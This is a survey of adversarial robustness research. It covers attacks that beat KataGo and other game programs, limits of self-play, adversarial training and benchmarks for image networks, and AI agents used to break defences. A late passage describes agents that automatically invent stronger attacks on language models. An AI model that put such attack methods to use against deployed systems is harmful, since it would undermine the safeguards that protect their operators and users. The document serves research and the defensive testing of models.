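People transfer the strategy to other Go programs better than the attacking program does. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then used its approach without a computer's help. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits. According to *Human games*, a page of game records on the project's website, he also won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, and 14 of 15 against a leading KataGo program on KGS. He also beat the KGS program after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would win virtually every game against any opponent.

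Other players used cyclic attacks against several more programs. A 5-kyu player, an ordinary club-level amateur, reported a successful attempt, according to a post in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*. Pelrine didn't need access to his opponents' networks, so keeping a program private does not protect it from a strategy learned on a public one.

### Training on cyclic positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original attacker could no longer beat KataGo when KataGo used a moderate amount of search.

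Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days. It won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 games when the network used 100,000 visits. Wu, posting as lightvector, wrote that KataGo had improved mostly in positions a few moves from the capture, and expected that a player could still exploit it by setting the trap earlier.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested networks with more than twice as much of this training. They found a new weakness in one from December 2023 that doesn't involve a ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, apparently to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, though it rarely works when KataGo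 searches much further.

Cyclic attacks also returned. Wu added examples of the gift attack and a newer cyclic attack to KataGo's training, and by May 2024 KataGo could withstand both. At 4,096 visits, the cyclic attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%. The team then trained another attacker, which formed larger rings and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues report that retraining raised an attacker's win rate against the defended program from 0% to 92%, with 8% of the computing used for the defence. They don't give the search level for the 92% result.

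### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's training relied on a collection of known positions, so the team also tried a defence that kept generating new attacks. In each round they trained the 2022 version of KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself to preserve its general strength.

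After nine rounds, KataGo could beat every attacker it had faced, as long as it used some search. The team then trained the last attacker again, and it won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. The published summary gives a 90% win rate, again without stating the search level, so the 42% figure is a better guide to how well KataGo resists attack at full strength.

A real attacker wouldn't have the intermediate versions of KataGo to practise on. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a separate attacker from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned the cyclic strategy. Using less than 5% of the defended program's computing, it still found a cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

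KataGo learned to stop the attack from each round, but what it learned did not work against the next one. To a person, these attacks look like small variations, and anyone who can stop one can probably stop them all. The defensive training also made KataGo slightly weaker at ordinary Go. The undefended network won 66% of games against it when both had 4,096 search visits.

### A vision transformer

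All the programs that had lost to the cyclic attack probably used convolutional networks, which analyse the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch through self-play. It reached roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals.

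The original attacker, which had never played against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer and found it the easiest of the defended programs to attack. The transformer misjudged a ring even on an 11 by 11 board, giving White a 79.9% chance of winning in a position that Black was winning. When the team changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7%.

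The weakness can therefore occur without convolution. The test doesn't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better, and other designs may help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines convolution with a transformer, which Tseng and colleagues describe as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable.

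### How much harder did the attacks become?

The table gives the attackers' win rates at three levels of search. The last column compares the computing used to train each attacker, including any earlier version it was built on, with that used to train the program it attacked.

| Defended program | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
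| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger rings | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, last attacker | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, separate attacker | 81% | 4% | – | under 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The defences made a strong attack require more computing power. The original attacker needed 2,223 GPU-days to win 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The last attacker in the nine-round experiment needed 7,337 GPU-days in total and won only 59%. Against the December 2023 network, the cyclic attacker settled on almost the same arrangement of stones in every game, which suggests that the network had fewer weaknesses left to exploit.

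An attacker that starts from existing work needs much less new computing. The one that beat the May 2024 network needed 293 GPU-days on top of its earlier training. The nine-round defence did not slow the attack at low search. The separate attacker reached a 60% win rate at 256 visits with less computing than the original attacker had needed against undefended KataGo.

The transformer is a special case because it took only 563 GPU-days to train, and the final stage of the attack alone took 409. The experiment therefore shows that the program was vulnerable, but not that exploiting it took little compute.

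Blocking a known attack takes much less computing than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues infer that training a Go program against enough attacks might make it fully robust, but that current methods find new attacks too slowly.

### Free practice against a fixed opponent

These attackers could play as many games as they liked against an unchanging copy of KataGo. Anyone can do this with a program they can download. The owner of a private program could limit the number of games, watch for suspicious play or update the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it. None of the experiments tested these measures.

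The low win rates at high search are also hard to interpret. The separate attacker in the nine-round experiment had stopped improving by the time its training ended, which might mean either that KataGo was secure at 4,096 visits or that the attacker needed more training. The original attacker also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The last attacker won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, so the same defended program still had weaknesses with that much search.

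The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo began releasing a larger design that month, but Tseng and colleagues left it out because their software did not support it. KataGo has since released transformer networks as well. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that these networks produce fewer misreadings of complicated fights. No one appears to have published a test of the cyclic attack on any newer KataGo network, so nobody knows how well the current ones would withstand a freshly trained attacker.

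## Why does self-play leave gaps, and what does success at a game show?

In theory, self-play should produce a program that no opponent can exploit. In a small game such as noughts and crosses, a program can store a value for every position and play itself until it has reached each one many times. The values of finished games become correct first, because the rules determine who has won. The program can then compare the moves available one move earlier and correct those values, and it gradually works back to the opening in the same way. Real self-play can fall far short of this, as KataGo's losses to an attacker of beginner's strength show.

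### Measuring exploitability

Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player with an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average against any opponent, provided that the players take each side equally often. Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ is from this:

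$$\mathrm{Exploitability}=\frac{1}{2}\Big(\max_{\pi_1'}u_1(\pi_1',\pi_2)+\max_{\pi_2'}u_2(\pi_1,\pi_2')\Big)$$

$u_1$ and $u_2$ are the players' average results, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and each maximum is what the best possible opponent would score. In rock-paper-scissors, always choosing rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent can win every round by playing paper. Choosing rock half the time, paper a quarter of the time and scissors a quarter of the time has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. Choosing all three equally often has an exploitability of 0.

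Researchers have computed exploitability exactly for one form of two-player poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points. Go has about $10^{170}$, too many for an exact calculation. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Finbarr Timbers and colleagues proposed estimating it by training an opponent against a frozen copy of the program, as in the attack on KataGo. The estimate is a lower bound, because a better opponent may exist. If the opponent that won 65% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero played both colours equally often, the copy's exploitability was at least 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. The same calculation for the cyclic attack gives KataGo an exploitability of at least about 0.95 at 4,096 visits.

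### When beating the last version is not progress

A program that learns by self-play improves by beating recent versions of itself. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that this works only if a version that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. That holds in a transitive game, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as one where A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive. A program that always plays rock loses to a new version that plays paper, which loses to one that plays scissors. The version that beats scissors plays rock, so it is no better than the first, even though each version beat the one before.

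Real games contain such cycles too. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counted them using a table $A$ built from records of online chess games, with $A_{ij}=1$ if strategy $i$ beats strategy $j$ and 0 otherwise. The diagonal entry $(A^3)_{ii}$ is the number of three-step cycles through strategy $i$. *JiangJun* (2023) applied similar measures to over 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and also found cycles in the self-play of an AlphaZero-style program. Cycles were most common among strategies that won 40% to 60% of the time, and rarer among stronger and weaker ones.

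This agrees with *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020), which compares games to a spinning top. Height represents overall strength, and width represents the number of cycles at that strength. The shape is widest in the middle and narrows to a point. The paper concludes that training needs a population of different strategies to get past the wide part, where a program might otherwise keep cycling between strategies without getting stronger overall.

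Few cycles should remain at a superhuman program's level of skill, but KataGo is part of one. It beats any novice, a novice beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo. Studies that count cycles in existing games could not have found this one, because nobody had played the attacker's strategy before. KataGo may also be much further from perfect play than its record against people suggests. Go has no hidden information, so a perfect player would at least break even against everyone, and only imperfect players can be part of a cycle. The cycle therefore confirms that KataGo has a weakness but doesn't explain where it came from.

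### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

Self-play mainly covers the positions that two strong copies of a program reach when both are trying to win. *Approximate Exploitability* notes that an opponent can use legal moves to lead the program to other positions, either on purpose or by playing badly. This is a form of distribution shift whose direction an opponent can choose.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, explains that the cyclic attacks work because groups that form a ring are rare in self-play. Fights in which two groups race to capture each other come in enormous variety, and even professionals who have studied them all their lives find many of them difficult. KataGo learns ordinary fights well because self-play produces plenty of them, but what it learns does not carry over well enough to groups that form a ring.

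Rings also vary in many ways that affect the outcome, including their size, the number of liberties each group has and whether the group inside can survive. If ten such features had only three settings each, there would be $3^{10}=59{,}049$ kinds of ring. Wu expects an attacker in training to find one or two weaknesses among these, more or less by chance, and then stop looking. That would explain why training KataGo against one cyclic attack left it vulnerable to the next.

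The "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones, seems to have nearly the opposite cause. It depends on the rule against repeating an earlier position, which affects very few positions. The same arrangement of stones is fairly common in ordinary games, where the order of moves usually makes it harmless. Wu found that the network's output for these positions hardly changed when he switched to a different version of the rule. His best guess is that the network has learned to treat the shape as safe, even in the rare case where it is not. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it much more easily than a misjudged ring.

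Wu's expert explanation fits the evidence well, but nobody has tested it with a controlled experiment that varies how often rings appear in self-play from the start while keeping everything else the same.

### Nim, where partial patterns do not help

Better coverage may not be enough if the network has trouble representing the right rule. Zhou and Riis studied this problem in *Impartial Games* (2022; published in *Machine Learning* in 2026) using Nim, a children's game with a complete mathematical solution. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

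To find out who is winning, write the heap sizes in binary and add them without carrying, so that each column gives 0 if it contains an even number of ones and 1 if it contains an odd number. For heaps of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3, this gives

$$001\oplus 010\oplus 100\oplus 100\oplus 011=000$$

The result is the nim-sum. When it is zero, the player to move loses against correct play. Any move changes exactly one heap, which makes the nim-sum nonzero, and the opponent can always make it zero again. The empty board also has a nim-sum of zero, so the opponent eventually takes the last counter.

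The last heap began the game with nine counters. If we hide it, the visible heaps have a nim-sum of 3, so the player to move is losing only if the hidden heap contains exactly three counters. With other visible heaps the losing size might be different, but there is always exactly one between 0 and 9. If all ten sizes are equally likely, the player to move has a 10% chance of being in a losing position, whatever the visible heaps contain. Seeing four of the five heaps thus gives no information about the winner. In Go or chess, by contrast, someone who sees most of the board can usually guess who is ahead, so a network can start with partial patterns and refine them.

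Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program to play Nim on boards with five, six and seven heaps. The heaps started with 1, 3, 5 and so on counters, up to 13 in the seventh heap. Zhou and Riis then checked whether the program's value network could tell winning positions from losing ones. The last column of the table shows the score of a network that always answers "win", which follows from the rules of Nim if every position is equally likely.

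| Heaps | Possible positions | Value network's accuracy | Always answering "win" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% | 93.6% |

Zhou and Riis treat 50% as the result of random guessing and count the 90% on the small board as success. But most Nim positions are wins for the player to move, so the 90% doesn't show that the network learned to recognise the losing ones.

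The program's choice of moves is better evidence. With five heaps, the policy network picked the best move far more often than chance, but with seven it did so barely more often than chance. Search did not always help. In one position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the largest heap. The policy network gave 97.4% of its probability to taking eight, and after more than four million simulated continuations, the search had tried the winning move only about nine times. In a position with six heaps, where the policy network gave its wrong choice a lower probability, the search did find the winning move.

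Two further experiments suggest that the main difficulty is the rule itself. When Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with lookup tables on the five-heap board, the program chose the best move about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as with the policy network. They also changed the game so that each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy in that version is to take one counter at a time, and the original kind of network learned it within ten rounds of training.

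These experiments were small, with one type of network and at most 100 simulations per move in training. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they have not proved AlphaZero's method cannot master Nim, and other network designs might do better. They also found a related failure in Leela Chess Zero, a much more heavily trained program. In a position from a real game, it examined over a million positions and still missed a forced checkmate in five moves, although conventional chess programs find such mates almost instantly.

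### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis call a program a champion if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, and an expert if it finds the best move in every position that legal play can produce. A champion can avoid situations that it handles badly. Suppose a game of Nim starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap, after which players can only take one counter at a time. A program that memorises this one move is a champion. An expert must also be able to tell whether the number of single counters is odd or even in any position, which is hard for networks to learn.

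KataGo is not even a champion in this strict sense, since the attackers also beat it starting from an empty board. It had beaten its usual opponents without having to handle large rings, but a new opponent could force it to deal with them.

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (July 2026), Kong, Ram and Yu tested the difference in two other games. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. In Chomp, players choose a square on a rectangular board and remove it along with everything below and to the right. Whoever takes the poisoned top-left corner loses. Exact solvers exist for both games, so the researchers could check every move. They trained some programs by self-play alone and others with an extra loss term that rewarded the solver's choices.

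| Game | Training | Correct moves in full games | Games without a mistake | Correct moves from random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | With solver | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Self-play | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | With solver | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Self-play | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
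| Chomp, 10 × 11 | With solver | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

The program in the last row played every full game perfectly but had not mastered the game. It made mistakes in 6 of 35 random positions, many of which it would probably never reach from its own opening. The samples are small, and some of the Connect Four errors may be harmless, because the solver ranks a quick win above a slow one.

In the games that Kong and colleagues examined, programs trained by self-play alone played perfectly on square Chomp boards. The first player can win there by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves two equal arms, and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. No such simple rule works on the rectangular boards, where the self-play programs made a mistake on the first move of every game.

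The same study shows how self-play can preserve its own errors. A value network learns from the results of games, so it learns the wrong value whenever a player wins from a lost position because the opponent missed the right reply. In Connect Four, this happened in 117 of the 814 lost positions, or 14%. The same could happen in Go if neither copy of KataGo finds the moves that capture a ring. The ring would survive, and the network would learn to rate the position as good for the ring's owner.

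### Small changes to a familiar game

Programs that learn games without self-play also have gaps. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested programs trained on Atari video games. Earlier tests had mostly made the games harder, so lower scores might only have reflected the added difficulty. Blüml and colleagues mainly made the games easier. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in one of the modified versions all the cars stand still.

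In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position is almost as good a guide as the ball's. Earlier work had found that trained programs use the paddle's position as a shortcut. Blüml and colleagues made the opposing paddle stop whenever the ball was moving towards the program, which removes the cue without making the opponent stronger.

Each program had trained on 200 million frames, about 39 days of play at normal speed, but all did worse on average in the altered games. Even IMPALA, which had the best results, lost more than half of its score in 10 of 15 games, although its average across a wider set of altered games was still above that of expert humans. Changes of colour did not affect programs that first identify the objects on the screen, but most changes to the gameplay still lowered their scores sharply.

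About 130 people played the same 15 games. They practised the original version for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played the altered version. Their scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in one and fell clearly in *Ms. Pac-Man*, whose altered version had a new maze. Everyone played the altered version last, so extra practice may explain part of the improvement. People also already know that stationary cars are harmless, which the programs had no chance to learn. Still, the programs' large losses on easier games are good evidence that a high score can depend on details people would consider irrelevant.

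*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, May 2026) tested a harsher change, in which an attacker removes some of a program's legal actions before it chooses. In the largest of several small poker games, the program's average result per hand was −0.09 without interference, −0.63 when actions were removed at random, and −3.00 when a second program learned which ones to remove. The learned attack may have done more damage partly because it removed actions in more situations. When Kujur matched the number of situations in a smaller game, the results were −1.03 for random removal and −2.32 for the learned attack. The learned attack also did more damage than random removal in two simple grid games. Further training did not restore the poker program's results.

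Kujur's experiment is weaker evidence of fragile learning than the Atari results. Even a perfect poker player would lose money if they could not fold or raise at critical moments, and more training would not help. The experiment mainly shows that a few decisions matter much more than the rest, and that an attacker who controls the available actions can find them.

### From games to recognition

A game program's record is an average over the opponents it has met, much as clean accuracy is an average over ordinary photographs. If $w(o)$ is the program's chance of beating opponent $o$, and $q$ describes how often it meets each one, then its record estimates the first of these quantities, while its robustness depends on the second:

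$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim q}\big[w(o)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{o}\,w(o)$$

Ratings reveal little about the minimum, because human champions and rival programs try to play good moves and seldom test strategies that look terrible.

Go gives a developer nearly every advantage. The rules never change, the program receives the whole board position without error, the final score is indisputable, and self-play provides unlimited practice against an opponent that plays to win. A developer of a face recogniser or a tumour detector has none of these advantages. If a superhuman Go program can still have serious weaknesses under such good conditions, a high average score should not reassure anyone about a recognition system developed under worse ones.

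That is a sound objection to treating skill as proof of robustness, since one clear counterexample is enough. It shows much less about how fragile any particular recognition system is, because the attacks differ. A cyclic attack takes well over a hundred moves, which gives KataGo many chances to escape. Its inventors also needed thousands of GPU-days of training against a fixed opponent. An attacker who has an image network's weights can often alter a picture to fool it in a few seconds, so in this respect recognition systems are easier targets.

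The Go attack also leads the game into positions unlike those seen in training, whereas an altered photograph stays very close to an ordinary one. The Go attack is therefore more like a deliberately chosen distribution shift. The Atari results are the closer comparison for recognition systems that no one has a reason to attack, because those programs failed after simple changes that nobody had optimised to make them fail.

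Defenders of game programs can reply that KataGo still beats every human in normal play, and that an imperfect program is not necessarily unsafe. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) likewise says that the Nim results do not diminish what self-play has achieved in chess and Go. Few tasks require the best move in every position, and people are far from perfect too. A developer who wants perfect play in Nim can program the formula.

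The reply is right that a weakness need not cause harm. How much it matters depends on how much harm a mistake does and whether someone gains by causing it. An amateur who captures KataGo's ring of stones hurts nobody, but a fraudster with an equally reliable trick against a bank's face recogniser could steal money.

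## How far can a system be trained to withstand attack, and does scale help?

KataGo became harder to beat when its developers trained it against its attackers. Adversarial training works in much the same way for image networks, by training them on pictures altered to fool them. No other general defence has held up as well against small changes to an image. But adversarial training takes a lot of computing, makes networks less accurate on ordinary photographs, and protects mainly against the kind of change used in training.

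### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on unaltered photographs. If an attacker may add any change $\delta$ from a permitted set $S$, the loss that matters is the highest one the attacker can reach. Adversarial training minimises the average of this worst-case loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta\in S}\ L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

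The attacker's problem is the maximum, and the developer's problem is the minimum.

For a weighted sum with two classes, the maximum has an exact formula. Let $y$ be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. An attacker who may change each value by $\varepsilon$ can push the score the wrong way by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, so the worst-case logistic loss is

$$\log\Big(1+e^{-\left(y\,w\cdot x\,-\,\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\right)}\Big)$$

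When a system is trained to withstand attack, any weight it puts on a pattern also gives the attacker a way to change the score. In the earlier example, a faint pattern moved each brightness value by 0.02 toward the right animal, while the attacker could move it by 0.031. Each unit of weight on that pattern adds 0.02 to the correct score but lets the attacker subtract 0.031, so training lowers the loss by shrinking the weight to zero, whereas ordinary training would have increased it.

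A deep network has no such formula, so the developer estimates the maximum with projected gradient descent. One training step works like this:

1. Take a batch of photographs and their correct labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack each photograph, typically with seven to ten small steps from a random start within the budget.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked photographs, using the original labels.
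4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights a little to lower it.
5. Throw the attacked photographs away and start again with the next batch.

The attacks have to be new each time because the weights have changed, and last week's adversarial examples may no longer fool the network.

Step 4 treats the attacked photograph as fixed, although the worst change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this simplification. At a maximum, a slight shift in $\delta$ has no first-order effect on the loss, so the developer can ignore it. The theorem assumes a smooth network and an exact maximum, and real training has neither. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry and colleagues found that the method worked anyway, and the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

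"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" also found that robust networks need to be larger than ordinary ones. Small networks that could learn to read digits with ordinary training assigned every image to the same class under adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the paper's adversarially trained wide network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack at 8/255.

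Most later methods change the loss or the data and keep the basic loop. A popular one called TRADES trains on the unaltered photograph and adds a penalty if an attack can change the network's output:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in S}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A larger $\beta$ buys more robustness at the expense of clean accuracy.

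### What the training costs and what it covers

On CIFAR-10, training against a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much compute per training step as ordinary training, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Training against one-step attacks takes less compute but risks catastrophic overfitting, and a bigger network doesn't remove that risk. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, two fast training methods left a large network with 0% robust accuracy.

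The more basic limitation is that the developer must choose the set $S$ before training, and the formula reduces the loss only for changes in that set. If $S$ contains changes of up to 8/255 per value, training includes no rotated pictures, stickers or changes of 16/255. Some protection does carry over to other attacks. Madry and colleagues' digit network, trained against changes of up to 0.3 of the brightness range per pixel, also resisted attacks that limited the total length of the change. But its accuracy dropped sharply once the limit per pixel rose slightly above 0.3.

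Developers can train on several kinds of change at once, but they can't list every kind in advance. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, make this their main objection to adversarial training. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing, describes a comparison that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could pick the most damaging option, the models did worse than random guessing. How serious this is depends on how large the strongest changes were, but it shows that a model can do well on average over many attacks and still fail almost completely against one of them.

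### Where the results stand

RobustBench lists 98 defended CIFAR-10 models tested against perturbations of up to 8/255. One trained with Madry and colleagues' method has 44.04% robust accuracy. The top-ranked model, from Bartoldson and colleagues, has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy.

Bunzel gives a score of 75.28% for the most robust model in VanillaBench, but that figure comes from the standard test alone. The model modifies the first-place one by adding an operation that removes small variations in the network's features. A stronger attack designed around that operation reduced the score to 73.10%, slightly below the first-place model's score.

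Bunzel also measured how much clean accuracy defended models lose. The table covers all 186 models in VanillaBench. In the second row, the limit is on the total length of the change. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Test | Models | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Points below best ordinary model | Points below same design, trained normally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
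| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, length 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the fairer measure of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models often use stronger designs. It covers only the 90 models whose exact design also had a published accuracy under ordinary training, and those published figures come from different training recipes. The averages also include many old models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 are only 5.9 points below the best ordinary model, but the ten most robust CIFAR-100 models are 21.2 points below.

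Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can recover some accuracy. Two such combinations on RobustBench have about 95.2% clean accuracy and robust accuracies of 68.06% and 69.71%.

The newest models in both lists date from 2024. Later work mostly compares training methods on small networks, where progress has been slow. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports that the same small network design reached 50.09% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a method from 2020 and 50.75% with one from 2025. Clean accuracy rose by about one point. Most of the improvement at the top of RobustBench must therefore have come from something other than better loss functions.

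### Why so many defences failed

Many defences that avoided the extra computation of adversarial training looked just as good when first published. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Four models near the bottom of RobustBench have clean accuracies of 89% to 94% but robust accuracies of 0% to 1.35%.

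Often the defence had hidden the gradient. An attack that follows the gradient can fail because the network is robust or because the gradient is useless. Suppose a network scores the correct label 5 points above the only plausible alternative. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to the probability of the wrong label, here about 0.7%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes no predictions, so the network is exactly as easy to fool as before. But the lead is now 500 points, and the probability of the wrong label is about $10^{-217}$, which standard computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then zero too, so the attack can't change the input and the network appears robust.

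Other defences leave a gradient but make it misleading. k-Winners-Take-All, for example, keeps only the largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which values survive, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites the defence as a warning to designers of similar components. RobustBench lists its robust accuracy as 18.50% under the standard test and 7.40% after a longer search. On another model with the same defence, a tailored attack reduced robust accuracy to 0.16%.

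Weak tests can also make a useless addition look like an improvement. Gonçalves and colleagues compared several components, including their own, A3, that developers can insert into an adversarially trained network. The results here are for a small network on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | 20-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
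| With CAS (2021) | 82.45% | 50.02% | 43.40% |
| With CIFS (2021) | 80.62% | 51.30% | 43.65% |
| With A3 (2026) | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |

CAS and CIFS seem to help under the 20-step attack, but both make the network slightly worse under the stronger test. A3 still helps under the stronger test, but its gain shrinks from 9.5 points to 3. The difference suggests that part of the apparent gain comes from making the weaker attack less effective, and an attack tailored to A3 might reduce its gain further.

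### AutoAttack and adaptive tests

AutoAttack, the standard test on RobustBench, combines four attacks so that a defence that blocks one is less likely to block them all. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. The first raises the cross-entropy loss, and the second uses a ratio of differences between scores, which multiplying every score by 100 does not change. The third searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two labels. The fourth uses no gradient and instead alters square patches at random, keeping the alterations that help.

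When Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, they retested over 50 defended models. According to Talluri, they measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points.

A fixed test also has fixed weaknesses, and designers can fit their defences to it, even without meaning to. Adaptive attacks avoid this problem. If a defence contains a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, the attacker can run the real step when computing the output but treat it as smooth when computing the gradient. Attackers used this method on the model that fell from 75.28% to 73.10%. Another entry on RobustBench scored 71.28% under AutoAttack and 64.20% when the attackers also tried images that fooled the network it was built from. RobustBench lists both the AutoAttack score and the lowest figure anyone has found, and flags models for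 which AutoAttack may be unreliable.

Defences that use randomness need careful testing. In diffusion purification, the defender adds random noise to each image and then has an image generator remove it, hoping that this also removes the attacker's change. Talluri describes work by Kassis and colleagues (2025) showing that the testers who reported encouraging early results had computed the gradients through the generator incorrectly and had tried too few random draws. With both errors corrected, the defence failed, even when it took a majority vote over several cleaned copies of each image.

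The number of draws matters because an attacker can try again. If an altered picture gets past the defence on 20% of draws, it will usually fail in a single trial, but an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of getting through at least once.

### Can AI agents do the testing?

Adaptive attacks take expert time, so most defences are never tested against one. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure whether AI agents could carry out these attacks. An agent receives the paper that describes a defence and the program that implements it, and must produce images that defeat the defence. The benchmark has 51 implementations taken from research projects and 24 rewritten as clean teaching exercises.

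In early 2025, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but 13% of the research implementations. The agent that did best on the research implementations broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. Giving an agent a published paper that explained how to break the defence did not help much, which suggests that messy code was a bigger obstacle than a lack of ideas. These scores are too old to show what current agents can do.

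By March 2026, agents were also inventing attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), an agent repeatedly modified existing attack algorithms, tested the results and kept what worked. The resulting attacks on language models were better than those people had designed. The method needed white-box access, and the work didn't cover image defences. But the same search should work against them, because it is just as easy to measure whether an altered image fools the network. Defences that have survived only a fixed test may therefore face much more thorough attacks that take little effort to produce.

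### Robustness with a proof

A defender can avoid this contest by proving that no attack within some limit can succeed. One small network on RobustBench provably labels 32.24% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly under any attack within 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the proof covers nearly every image that AutoAttack fails to break. But the network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%, because it has to be simple enough to analyse.

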